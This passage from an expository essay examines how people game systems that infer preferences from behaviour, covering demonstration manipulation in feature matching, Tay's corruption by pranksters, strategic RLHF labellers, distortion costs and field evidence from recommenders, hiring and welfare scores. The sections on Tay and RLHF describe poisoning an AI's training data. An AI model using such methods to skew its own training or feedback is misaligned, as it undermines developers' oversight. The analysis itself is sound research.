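The opportunity to mislead a learner matters little unless someone can work out how to do it. Fickinger and colleagues showed that this calculation is manageable for feature matching, a widely used family of methods.

A feature-matching program summarises each trajectory by a list of totals, such as how many steps a person spent on grass. It assumes that the demonstrators usually choose well, and finds the reward function that makes the full set of demonstrations most likely. Under that reward function, the robot's expected totals equal the average of the demonstrators' totals, so anyone who shifts the average also changes the robot's behaviour.

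A strategic demonstrator can work backwards from this. Let φ(τⱼ) stand for the totals in person j's demonstration, and φᵢ* for the totals that person i would like the robot to produce. With N demonstrators, person i looks for the trajectory τᵢ that minimises

‖φ(τᵢ) − (Nφᵢ* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ φ(τⱼ))‖².

The term in brackets is N times person i's ideal minus the sum of what the others have demonstrated, which is the demonstration that would bring the average exactly to that ideal. Person i may not be able to perform it, so the formula gives the feasible trajectory whose totals are closest to it in squared distance.

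Suppose two people show a robot how to divide ten minutes between sweeping and dusting, and the robot averages their demonstrations. One of them wants six minutes of sweeping and expects the other to demonstrate two. An honest demonstration would give an average of four, while sweeping for the full ten minutes (2 × 6 − 2) would bring the average to six. If the other person swept for eight minutes instead, the best demonstration would be only four. Whether the first person should exaggerate or understate their preference, and by how much, therefore depends on what the other person does.

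Checking every trajectory would take too long because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Fickinger and colleagues instead solve for how often the demonstrator should be in each situation and take each action at every step. These frequencies obey linear constraints, so the task becomes a standard least-squares problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

To do the calculation, a demonstrator must know, or guess well, what the others will demonstrate. If the ideal demonstration is out of reach, the closest feasible totals may not be the ones that benefit the demonstrator most, so the earlier version calls the solution an approximate best response. The method applies only to feature matching, so it doesn't show that every predictor is this easy to mislead.

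Fickinger and colleagues tried the method on two simulated people and a robot in a grid of 5 by 6 squares, with three features and 40 steps. The second person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worthless to the second, the solver found a dishonest trajectory that served the second person better by changing the reward the program inferred and the path the robot took. The second person's score included the reward from the demonstration itself, so the dishonest trajectory was better even after counting the reward lost while demonstrating. In the later version, the team reported that the solver needed very little time. The test confirms that the learner can reward dishonesty, but it involved no human demonstrators, who might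 have failed to spot the opportunity or declined to use it.

### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn conversation from the messages it received. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They point out that the people Tay learned from knew they could manipulate it. Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate an ordinary person, while its users wanted entertainment, which for the pranksters meant offensive comments.

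The pranksters sent a great many extreme messages. Sending extreme messages resembles the exaggeration in the least-squares formula, in which someone overstates a preference to pull a compromise towards it. The volume exploits a separate weakness, because a system that learns from every message gives more influence to people who send more. Conitzer and colleagues discuss a related safeguard for online voting, false-name-proofness, under which nobody can benefit from taking part through several accounts.

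Tay is evidence that some people will change what they write to steer a system that learns from it, and can learn how within a day. It is only loosely an example of Gibbard's theorem, because Microsoft wasn't using it to make a collective decision, and the pranksters acted as a group, while the theorem concerns what one person can gain alone.

### Gaming the training labels

A predictor also needs examples to learn from. To infer a ranking from parking fees, the council first needs records from people whose rankings it already knows, or thinks it knows. These rankings are the training labels, and they usually come from surveys, past votes or other choices. People can therefore influence predictions by misreporting their preferences when the labels are collected, without changing their habits.

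Language models already depend on labels of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers use these judgments to train a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. Two of them give it 6, while the third thinks it deserves 3. If the third rater reports 3, the average is 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what that rater wants. The least-squares formula also leads to a report of 0, because three times 3 minus the others' total of 12 is −3, and the lowest permitted rating is 0. If the system used the median instead, the result would be 6 whether the third rater reported 3 or 0.

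Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with multiple labellers who have different preferences and each want to influence the final model. They found that two recent methods designed for diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case reduce everyone's average benefit to almost nothing, even though a very good result was available. In their example, the labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody. The method treats this as a real preference, which changes the final model in ways that do matter.

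Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a strategyproof training method, one in which no labeller can gain by lying, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of labellers. Their proof treats training as an election, with labellers as voters and the model's possible actions as candidates. If a training method is strategyproof, so is the matching voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that rule must follow one labeller or choose between two fixed actions. Following one labeller does badly when everyone else disagrees with them, and choosing between two fixed actions does badly when both are nearly worthless. As a partial remedy, the researchers estimate each labeller's preferences separately and combine the estimates with a median. Under further assumptions this is approximately strategyproof, and the possible gain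 from lying shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons.

A label can have more influence than a ballot when a predictor uses it to estimate other people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues propose a model that would estimate how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer. Developers could use it to simulate a vote among a representative population. The model resembles the central predictor described earlier, and its estimates would depend on the people who supplied the training data.

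Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 440 park supporters, 400 library supporters and 160 drivers who want a car park but prefer the library to the park. The council surveys one typical person from each group and assigns everyone else the ranking of the surveyed person whose record is most like theirs. If all three answer honestly, the park wins with 440 votes. If the surveyed driver ranks the library first, the council counts all 160 drivers as library supporters, and the library wins with 560 votes. In an ordinary vote, one driver's ballot could not have overcome the park's 40-vote lead. A larger survey would give each answer less influence, but as long as the council surveys only some residents, their answers can affect the preferences it predicts for the rest.

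### How often, and at what price

As with ballots, the theorem does not establish how often people would gain by gaming. The comparison with the ballot gives a figure only if the predictor interprets natural behaviour correctly. That figure counts opportunities, which people may not notice. The ninth resident would have to know that the other eight are evenly split and start borrowing months before the decision. People who never vote strategically may be even less likely to plan their errands strategically. Vlek's slides reply to similar reassurance about voting with a quoted remark that the ignorance it requires is "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". Software that works out the best distortion could make such ignorance less common.

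The assumption that people can change their behaviour without any sacrifice is less realistic. The ninth resident needed only a few trips across town to borrow thirteen library books. But if the predictor used a year of purchases, journeys and messages, the resident might have to give up the car to pass as a library supporter, which would be hard for someone who wants a car park.

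## The case that honesty depends on what distortion costs

Giving up a car is a high price to pay for influencing one planning decision. A false ballot takes no more effort than an honest one, but people have to live out a false footprint, and they lose time, money or pleasure by doing so. That loss is the distortion cost. On this view, people game a predictor only when

(chance of changing the decision) × (gain if it changes) > distortion cost.

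Gibbard's theorem is consistent with this, because the proof for footprints assumed that people lose nothing by changing their behaviour. We could count each person's own behaviour as part of the outcome, but the theorem would then apply only if people might hold any preferences over combinations of behaviour and decision, including those of a driver who would happily live without a car. Assuming that people lose something by distorting their behaviour rules out such preferences, much as single-peakedness rules out a resident who ranks the library last.

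### Collegial mechanisms

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose for robots with several demonstrators relies on this cost. They call a mechanism collegial if people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work, before the robot takes over. Person i chooses the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))].

The first term is the person's own reward from the demonstration, weighted by β. The second is the reward they expect from what the robot does after seeing everyone's demonstrations, with τ₋ᵢ denoting those of the other people. When β is zero, the demonstration works like a vote, affecting the person's reward only through what the robot does.

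Their Proposition 2 assumes that the reward for each action is a whole number between 0 and M. If β is greater than M, every mechanism is straightforward, whatever rule the robot uses.

When the demonstration is one step and rewards are whole numbers, someone who picks anything other than a favourite action loses at least 1 unit of reward, which counts as at least β. The most they can gain is M, if the robot switches from an action that gives them nothing to one that gives them M. Since β exceeds M, they always lose more than they gain, so the favourite action is dominant. Proposition 3 covers rewards that are not whole numbers. If γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best action and their next best, anyone who deviates loses at least βγ, and the condition becomes β > M/γ.

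Longer demonstrations need a larger β. Over T steps the robot can give a person up to MT in total, while a small deviation may still lose them only 1 unit, so the same argument requires β > MT. Suppose two people each demonstrate for ten steps, and the first gets 1 unit for every step of sweeping and nothing for dusting. M is then 1, and suppose β is 2. If the other person starts by sweeping, the robot sweeps for ten steps only if the first person dusted at the first step and swept for the other nine, so that one step of dusting raises the first person's total from 20 to 28. If the other person starts by dusting, the robot sweeps only if the first person swept throughout, so the same step of dusting lowers the total from 30 to 18. The first person therefore has no dominant demonstration, even though β is greater than M. The robot's rule is contrived, but the proposition covers every mechanism,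 so the example counts against it. The proposition does hold if M caps the reward for a whole demonstration instead of a single step.

Ties cause a problem that no value of β can fix. Suppose a plurality vote counts three people's actions as their votes, and one of them likes the park and the library equally and dislikes the car park. This person should choose the park if the other two split between the park and the car park, but the library if they split between the library and the car park. The person loses nothing by switching between equal favourites, so they can decide purely by the effect on the result. Near-ties are almost as bad, because the bound M/γ grows without limit as γ shrinks.

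Proposition 4 shows how much a moderate cost helps when the bound can't be reached. It assumes three voters, three options, plurality voting and random tie-breaking. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, so the possible sets of utilities form a triangle. Fickinger and colleagues call a set of utilities manipulable if the voter's best choice depends on what the others do. One third of the triangle is manipulable when β is 0, and one ninth when β is 1.

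We can check these figures directly. An insincere vote can help only when the other two voters split between the voter's second and third choices. Voting for the favourite then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, and voting for the second choice makes it win. With utilities u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃, the insincere vote is better if (1 + β)u₂ > βu₁ + 1/3. This holds in a fraction 1/(3(1 + 2β)) of the triangle, which gives both published figures and falls to 1/63 when β is 10. The fraction never reaches zero, because some voters are always nearly indifferent between their top two options.

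The likely size of β depends on the decision. In the earlier version of their work, Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on the demonstration rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. This is discouraging for public decisions, because the outcome can last much longer than the period of the records. If residents' records cover three months and the building will stand for thirty years, the second period is 120 times as long as the first. In the later version's grid simulation, the strategic demonstrator had reason to be honest only when β was above 100. That number isn't comparable with the bounds, because the solver measured the value of influencing the robot by squared distance. Fickinger and colleagues also argue that Tay would have come to no harm if it had learned from people's work accounts, where profanity has consequences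 for the writer. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

### The compromise nobody displays

Honest behaviour of this kind reveals only what each person likes best. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three actions, which the first person values at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and the second at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action is worth 0.8 to the pair together, while either favourite is worth 0.6. If both people are honest, the first demonstrates the first action and the second demonstrates the third. Two people who saw no value in the middle action would do the same, so no analysis of the demonstrations can tell the two pairs apart.

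A high distortion cost therefore keeps people honest by making their behaviour less informative about everything except their favourites. On a ballot, a voter can name a second choice without giving anything up, whether or not the answer is honest.

Fickinger and colleagues recover some of the missing information by letting the robot control the rewards. In each round every person picks an action, and the robot grants the reward only if that person has not picked the action before. People prefer their rewards sooner, so they pick their favourite action first, then their second favourite, and so on. An action earns 1 point for each person who picks it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. At the end the robot picks an action at random, with chances proportional to the points. The robot may also stop after any round and pick among all the actions with equal probability.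 The chance of this is small in each round but adds up to one half over the whole procedure.

In the example, the two favourites get 4/3 points each and the compromise gets 1. By direct calculation, the robot picks the compromise about 30 percent of the time once the random stops are included. The expected total value is 0.66, compared with 0.8 for always choosing the compromise and 0.6 for always choosing a favourite. Proposition 5 guarantees that, even in the worst case, the ratio of the best possible total to the expected total grows no faster than √(m log m), where m is the number of actions. A town using this method would have to let residents live with each option in turn, which is feasible for bus timetables but hardly for buildings.

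### The chance of being pivotal

The bounds on β are demanding partly because they allow for a person who is certain to be pivotal. In practice, the ninth resident has to guess whether they are pivotal. Suppose this resident values the library 6 units more than the park, and passing as a library supporter means giving up 2 units. If p is the chance that the false record turns a win for the park into a win for the library, faking has an expected gain of 6p, which exceeds the 2 units lost only if p is greater than one third. The same resident would cast an insincere ballot at any p above zero, provided it could not backfire.

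Faking can backfire, as when the other eight split 3–2–3 and the false record stops the car park from winning. Suppose the car park is worth 10 units more than the park, and let q be the chance that faking makes the park win when the car park would otherwise have won. Faking is then worthwhile only if 6p > 2 + 10q, even ignoring the smaller loss when the library wins instead of the car park. At q = 0.1, p has to be above one half.

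A resident who knew nothing about the neighbours would be far below these thresholds. If each of the other eight is equally likely to favour any of the three options, a direct count shows that faking turns a park win into a library win in about 10 percent of cases and loses a car park win in about 23 percent. The threshold also varies from person to person. It falls from one third to one twelfth for a retired resident with free afternoons, who can fake the record at a cost of 0.5 (again leaving out the chance of backfiring). Distortion costs therefore leave people with spare time and money more room for gaming.

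In a large electorate, even a small cost can be enough to deter distortion. Suppose 10,000 other people are each equally likely to favour the park or the library. The chance that they split exactly evenly is about 0.8 percent, so the false record has an expected gain of about 0.05, one fortieth of its cost. An even split is less likely still if one option is clearly ahead.

Economists call the general idea "strategy-proofness in the large." Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose it as a weaker standard than strategyproofness for designing markets. It requires honesty to be the best strategy for people who treat prices, or statistics that work like prices, as unaffected by their own reports. In a large enough market, honesty then comes within any chosen margin of the best strategy. They argue it is a useful second-best where exact strategyproofness is out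 of reach.

A large number of voters does not by itself make honesty exactly optimal, though. Leung, Lui and Pass (2015), in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, studied voters who don't know how the others will vote and treat each other ballot as an independent draw from the same distribution. They cite a theorem by McLennan about rules with at least three candidates that treat all voters alike and never choose a candidate when everyone prefers some other one. Such a rule can make honesty optimal under every belief of this kind only if it draws one ballot at random and elects that ballot's first choice. Leung and colleagues showed that allowing unreasonable results with a small probability ε hardly helps, since the rule must still stay within a multiple of ε of that lottery. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*,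 found that for rules that treat four or more alternatives alike, the guaranteed share of manipulable sets of rankings falls only with the cube of the number of voters.

If lying on a ballot has no cost, a voter who cares only about the result should lie even in a large electorate, where the incentive is tiny. But a distortion cost that stays the same as the electorate grows will eventually outweigh that incentive. This is the best argument for the middle view, since neither the cost nor the size of the electorate needs to be extreme.

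However, this argument holds only if each person has little influence on the outcome. If the council surveys three people and extrapolates to 1,000, each of the three has a large chance of changing the outcome and loses nothing by answering falsely. The argument therefore depends on the number of people whose data affect the estimate, which may be far smaller than the population.

### What a manipulator has to know

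The calculation also depends on how much information a voter has. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested how little a voter can know and still gain by voting strategically. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities and one of six summaries of the election, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate or a table of which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. It then submitted a ranking, which could be the honest one. The researchers measured the average gain over honest voting.

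Networks manipulating plurality did about as well knowing only the order of the candidates by first-place votes as they did knowing the actual counts. In two of the three models that generated the elections, the table of majorities was enough for sufficiently large networks to gain by manipulating all eight methods, though the gains varied widely. Borda was especially easy to exploit. Instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest candidates one by one, resisted manipulation by networks with limited information, although a manipulator with full information could gain quite a lot. In the third model, which placed voters and candidates on a plane, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating three of the methods.

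A rough opinion poll may therefore give a voter enough information to manipulate an election, at least under plurality. But the networks had advantages that the ninth resident lacks. They trained on many elections generated in the same way as the test elections, every other voter was sincere, and lying carried no penalty. The resident would also have to start leaving a false footprint months ahead, while a voter can wait for the last poll. A longer record raises the distortion cost and forces the manipulator to act on older information.

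*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a lie by the number of extra copies of a voter's true ballot that would be enough, in the worst case, to give that voter a result at least as good as the best lie would. Under plurality with n voters, that number is (n − 1)/2, rounded up. Under the Borda count with m candidates, it is m − 2, however many people vote.

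The nine-resident example fits both formulas. Under plurality, it would take four extra votes for the car park to match the effect of the ninth resident's false vote for the library, since three would only create a three-way tie that the park wins. Under Borda, a park supporter who ranks the library last achieves no more than adding one honest park supporter would. Berker and colleagues also proved that no rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win in some election can guarantee less than m − 2 for electorates of every size.

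Berker and colleagues interpret the number as the effort needed to deter a lie. If lying takes more effort than bringing that many like-minded neighbours to the polls, a voter does better to bring the neighbours. Borda does well on this measure but badly in the neural-network experiments, because the measure counts how many votes the worst lie is worth, while the experiments reflect how often and how easily voters can find a lie that helps them. The comparison with recruiting neighbours is also much weaker for a central predictor, because if the council already reads everyone's record, there are no absent supporters left to bring.

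### Acting together

A group can be pivotal even when none of its members is. The town of 1,000 in the earlier example has 440 park supporters, 400 library supporters and 160 drivers who prefer the library to the park. Suppose the predictor reads each person's own record. If 41 drivers pass as library supporters, the library wins by 441 to 440. Each of the 41 loses 2 units by distorting their record and gains 6 from the library's win, ending up 4 units better off. A driver who did this alone would lose 2 units without changing the result.

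Each driver would do even better to leave the manipulation to 41 others and gain 6 units while giving up nothing. A successful manipulation is a public good for the drivers, so the free-rider problem that the Caltech team set out to solve protects the predictor here. This protection is weaker against groups that can watch their members or share the burden.

*Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013) describes another difficulty, which arises even with ballots. When several like-minded voters attempt the same manipulation, the result can be worse for them than if only one had tried. Suppose four of nine residents rank the park first, the library second and the car park last, one ranks them library, park, car park, and four rank them car park, library, park. Under Borda the library wins with 10 points, against 9 for the park and 8 for the car park. If one park supporter moves the library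 to last place, all three options have 9 points and the park wins the tie-break. If two do it, the car park wins with 10, the worst result for both. The park supporters need to agree on who will lie, and with footprints they would have to keep to that agreement for months.

### When costs reward disguise

Distortion costs can also make the revelation principle fail, and the proof for footprints relied on that principle. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) identifies when the principle still holds if misreporting is costly. Kephart and Conitzer (2021) published the results in a journal under the same title.

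Kephart shows how it can fail, using the example of a buyer who inspects a crate of produce. The produce may be fresh, decent or rotten, and the buyer wants to accept it unless it is rotten. A sale is worth 20 to the seller, who can use dyes and scents to make the produce seem better. Making decent produce look fresh costs 10. Making rotten produce look decent also costs 10, but making it look fresh costs 30.

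If the buyer accepts everything that doesn't look rotten, the seller spends 10 on disguising a rotten crate and makes a profit of 10. The buyer does better by accepting only produce that looks fresh. The seller will then spend 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, but not 30 to do the same for a rotten one, so the buyer accepts exactly the right crates. The buyer can't achieve this with any rule that leads the seller to leave every crate undisguised.

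Let c(a, b) be the cost to a person of type a of passing as type b, and assume anyone can pass as any other type at a finite cost. If the designer can use payments, the revelation principle holds whenever c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x) for any three types. This means that passing directly from a to x never costs more than the steps from a to b and from b to x combined. The produce example violates this condition, since 30 is more than 10 + 10.

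Voting normally involves no payments, which makes the condition much stricter. Suppose people of type b get their preferred result by passing as x. To make the system truthful, the designer has to attach that result to b's natural behaviour instead. But if people of type a find it easier to imitate b than x, some of them may now claim the result too. To rule this out whatever people want, all the lies open to any one person must be equally hard for that person. Ballots meet this condition because no lie takes any effort. Footprints almost never will, since a driver can pass as an occasional reader more easily than as a devoted one.

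A council that relies on distortion costs may therefore get its most accurate results from a system that makes people exaggerate. Suppose it counts residents as library supporters only if they borrow 40 books in three months. A real supporter who would normally borrow 25 might be willing to borrow another 15, while a driver who would normally borrow 8 might not be willing to borrow another 32. The council would then rank everyone correctly, but each library supporter would have borrowed 15 books they didn't want.

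## Do people shape their data when they know it is being used?

Finding out whether a driver would really borrow unwanted library books to influence a planning decision requires evidence about behaviour, not a theorem. The closest evidence comes from music listeners, job applicants, families claiming benefits and social media users, who all knew or suspected that an algorithm or formula would use what they did.

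### The music-player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people respond to songs partly to influence what a service will recommend later. A streaming service can't easily tell from its own records, because a "like" meant to steer the algorithm looks the same as one from a listener who simply enjoys the song. So the team built its own music player and varied only what it told people about the algorithm.

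The study recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs, or jump ahead within them. The player picked songs at random from a bank of 196, so participants' actions did not affect which songs came next.

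The team told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music at the end, and the other half that the study would find out what the general population likes. In the first session, everyone behaved as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some learned that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest received no hint.

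| Behaviour in the second session | Hint about likes, compared with no hint | Hint about listening time, compared with no hint | Promise of recommendations, compared with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | 3.0 more |
| Other clicks on the player | No clear change | No clear change | 6.9 more |
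| Average time per song | No clear change | No clear change | Shorter |
| Variation in time per song | Perhaps smaller | Perhaps larger | Smaller |

Participants who got the hint about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who got the hint about listening time. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8. The hint about listening time had less effect on how people listened. They may have spent longer on songs they wanted more of and less time on the others, but this result was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

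That difference is what we would expect if people distort their data less when doing so takes more effort, since sitting through a dull song is harder than clicking a button. It isn't strong evidence, because listening times vary a lot and a modest change would be hard to detect. People who expected recommendations also gave up some listening time by moving through the songs faster, presumably so that they could rate more of them.

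### Were they only trying to please the experimenter?

Participants in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation for the changes in behaviour. First, each participant heard only one description of the study's purpose, and it did not mention what the algorithm measured, yet the promise of recommendations changed every behaviour in the table. Second, people also changed behaviour that their instructions never mentioned. For example, those who got the hint about listening time used fewer likes. Third, participants under 35 responded to the promise with many more fast skips than older participants did, which a wish to please shared by both groups would not explain.

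These arguments work well against simple obedience, but the promise of recommendations may still have made the study more interesting, so that people clicked more without any plan. If participants followed the hints to get better recommendations, the hints should also have had more effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of this. People with nothing to gain also adjusted to the hints, perhaps from habits formed on real platforms.

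There is some evidence that people respond more when they have more to gain. The promise led to 4.7 more likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week, who probably cared more about good recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among the others. Overall, the experiment shows that people readily fit their behaviour to what they believe an algorithm measures, but it is weaker evidence that they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

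### What people do on their own accounts

After the sessions, the team asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate runs. On average, it labelled 47 percent as clearly describing such behaviour, 28 percent as not describing it and 25 percent as unclear. The 47 percent figure is only a rough estimate because it has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, presumably across the ten runs. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

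The answers are more informative about methods. Some participants ignore songs they like because they don't want a feed full of similar ones. One hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more bands of that kind. Another leaves a playlist running for a day or two to shift recommendations towards a genre. People use incognito mode to browse without being signed in when they look at things they don't want the algorithm to count. One keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends won't affect the recommendations. Another tries to be unpredictable by liking things at random and leaving the room with videos playing.

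Most of these people want the service to work better for them, and their interests largely match the service's own. The Blink-182 listener gave false information about one song to convey something true about their overall taste. No other listener loses by this, so it is not manipulation in the sense that matters for voting.

It does create a problem for anyone who reuses the data. If a town chose festival bands from its residents' streaming records, it would count this listener as a fan of a song they hate, even though they had never heard of the festival. The strongest version of the argument that prediction escapes Gibbard's theorem relies on old records, which people can't have distorted with the new decision in mind. The survey suggests that people may already have distorted them for other reasons. Such records would still be safe from gaming, but less accurate than they look.

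### When an AI decides who gets in

Job applicants have more reason than music listeners to mislead an algorithm, because they want it to select them whether or not they are the best choice. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, in which people consistently described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI, rather than a human, would judge them.

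One of the studies included a group that faced no assessment, to estimate how people normally see themselves. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.42 on average. The average was 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. These shifts are small, but they can matter near a cutoff. If an employer accepted only candidates who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them would probably have passed the cutoff anyway, since people's answers vary from one occasion to the next.

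In another study, 1,789 participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. They had a real incentive, because the ranking would determine whether they could join an exclusive pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score from 10 (most analytical) to 26 (most intuitive). The median was 16 for those who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for those who expected a person.

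Participants assumed that the algorithm preferred analytical people, though the researchers had not told them so. Their behaviour changed when the researchers challenged this assumption. In a further experiment, participants who first had to write down why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at presented themselves much as people did for a human assessor. In another, participants who had to explain why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition described themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human did.

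This weakens the case for protecting a predictor by keeping it secret. People who don't know how a model works may still act on a guess, and many of them may make the same guess. The resulting errors would all point the same way, so they would not cancel out in a large population as random errors do. If residents believed that a council's model favoured people who walk a lot, they might walk more, and the whole town might appear to want a park.

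The evidence from real hiring is thinner. Goergen and colleagues advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork in two versions, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. On the scale from intuitive to analytical, the 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average with the AI assessor and 4.02 with the human, but the team could not guarantee random assignment. In a survey of 1,421 applicants who had taken a company's game-based tests, those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them also reported adapting more, though the correlation was only 0.12. Most of the studies also measured self-descriptions, which people can easily change and which are therefore more like deliberate reports than records of behavior.

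### Poverty scores and the people who enter the data

Governments that lack reliable income records often use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from facts such as its housing, schooling and possessions. The formula predicts need rather than preferences, but it works like a predictor that uses footprints, and families can gain or lose money based on the result.

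Colombia began using a poverty score in the 1990s. It ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records covering about 18 million people. Municipal officials received the scoring formula some time after July 1997. From 1998 onwards, far more families scored just below 47 than just above it. Household surveys that did not affect benefits showed no such gap.

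Most of the detailed evidence points to local officials rather than families. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97 percent of them scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day and gave them all a score of 31. The gap at the threshold was also larger where mayoral elections were closer and an extra vote therefore mattered more to the politicians in charge. The evidence that families hid possessions or borrowed one another's children for the interview is only anecdotal.

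A council that predicts preferences would also face this risk. The ninth resident can alter only one footprint, with some effort, while an official who maintains the records could easily change thousands. The earlier argument that each person has too little influence to bother distorting their data does not apply to that official. Colombia later tightened its checks. According to Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation, the planning department added a prediction of people's "income-generating capacity" to the formula and set up a system to verify people's answers against 34 public and private databases.

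### Georgia's disappearing livestock

Families themselves manipulate a similar score in Georgia. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies a programme whose cash payments fall in steps as a household's score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. Households can ask for a new assessment a year after their first. About 10 percent of those just below 65,000 did so, compared with about 30 percent of those just above it. The rate of reassessments started by the welfare agency did not jump at that point.

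The jump alone doesn't prove dishonesty, because a family with a genuine complaint about its score also has more reason to appeal if it has just missed a higher payment. But when inspectors returned, families who had asked for the visit had become much less likely to report livestock than families the agency had chosen to reassess. Some had probably sold their animals, and others had hidden them or failed to mention them. McConnell and Millán-Quijano found no comparable change in land or in the quality of buildings, which are harder to move or misreport.

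This is some of the best evidence that how hard it is to distort data affects what people do. Families changed what they could change easily and left the rest alone. Manipulation still added, by a cautious estimate, 25 percent to what the government had initially spent on the households in the study. These families were poor, with a total income of around $100 a month, so the extra payment was worth considerable trouble.

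The families also knew more than a voter usually does. Scores bunched around 65,000 only after reassessment, when families had a first score to react to. A family just above the threshold could expect a slightly lower score to bring it more money, whatever its neighbours did. It therefore had a high chance of changing the decision and would keep the whole gain, whereas a resident trying to influence a town's decision has a lower chance of changing it and would share any gain with others.

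### Changing what other people see

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms. Of these, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds, even though the reasoning above suggests that hardly anyone would distort their data for a shared outcome. Many wanted to help creators they liked or supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman raising money, so that more people would see it. Others had avoided sensational or political posts so as not to spread them.

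Fedorova and colleagues think it unlikely that one such user makes much difference to a large platform. The users may overestimate their influence, or they may like supporting a cause, as many people vote in elections they don't expect to decide. Either way, clicking "like" takes almost no effort, so even a weak motive is enough. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that having only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome won't stop people from distorting their data if doing so is easy.

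Users also organise through movements. Fedorova and colleagues cite some whose members believe the algorithm suppresses marginalised creators and urge people to engage with those creators' posts or books. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. It can work because recommenders often infer one person's tastes from those of similar people. If the system has little information about readers with unusual tastes, it may offer them whatever the majority likes. Mainstream readers can help by showing interest in a niche book, provided they don't do it so much that the system misclassifies them as niche readers.

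Fedorova and colleagues tested this on reading records from the website Goodreads, using a small language model trained to recommend books. In their simulation, 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked popular books each added one of ten niche titles to their records, along with older books by the same niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers they were trying to help improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The distorted data gave some people a better result with little harm to others, although few real campaigns could recruit 80 percent of the majority.

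A campaign may need far fewer people. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add one song to a playlist they own. They took a model that the streaming service Deezer has used and trained it on a public set of a million Spotify playlists. The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the position of the new song matters. One method puts it right after the rarest song in the playlist. The data contain few examples of what follows a rare song, so even one more can strongly affect what the model recommends next.

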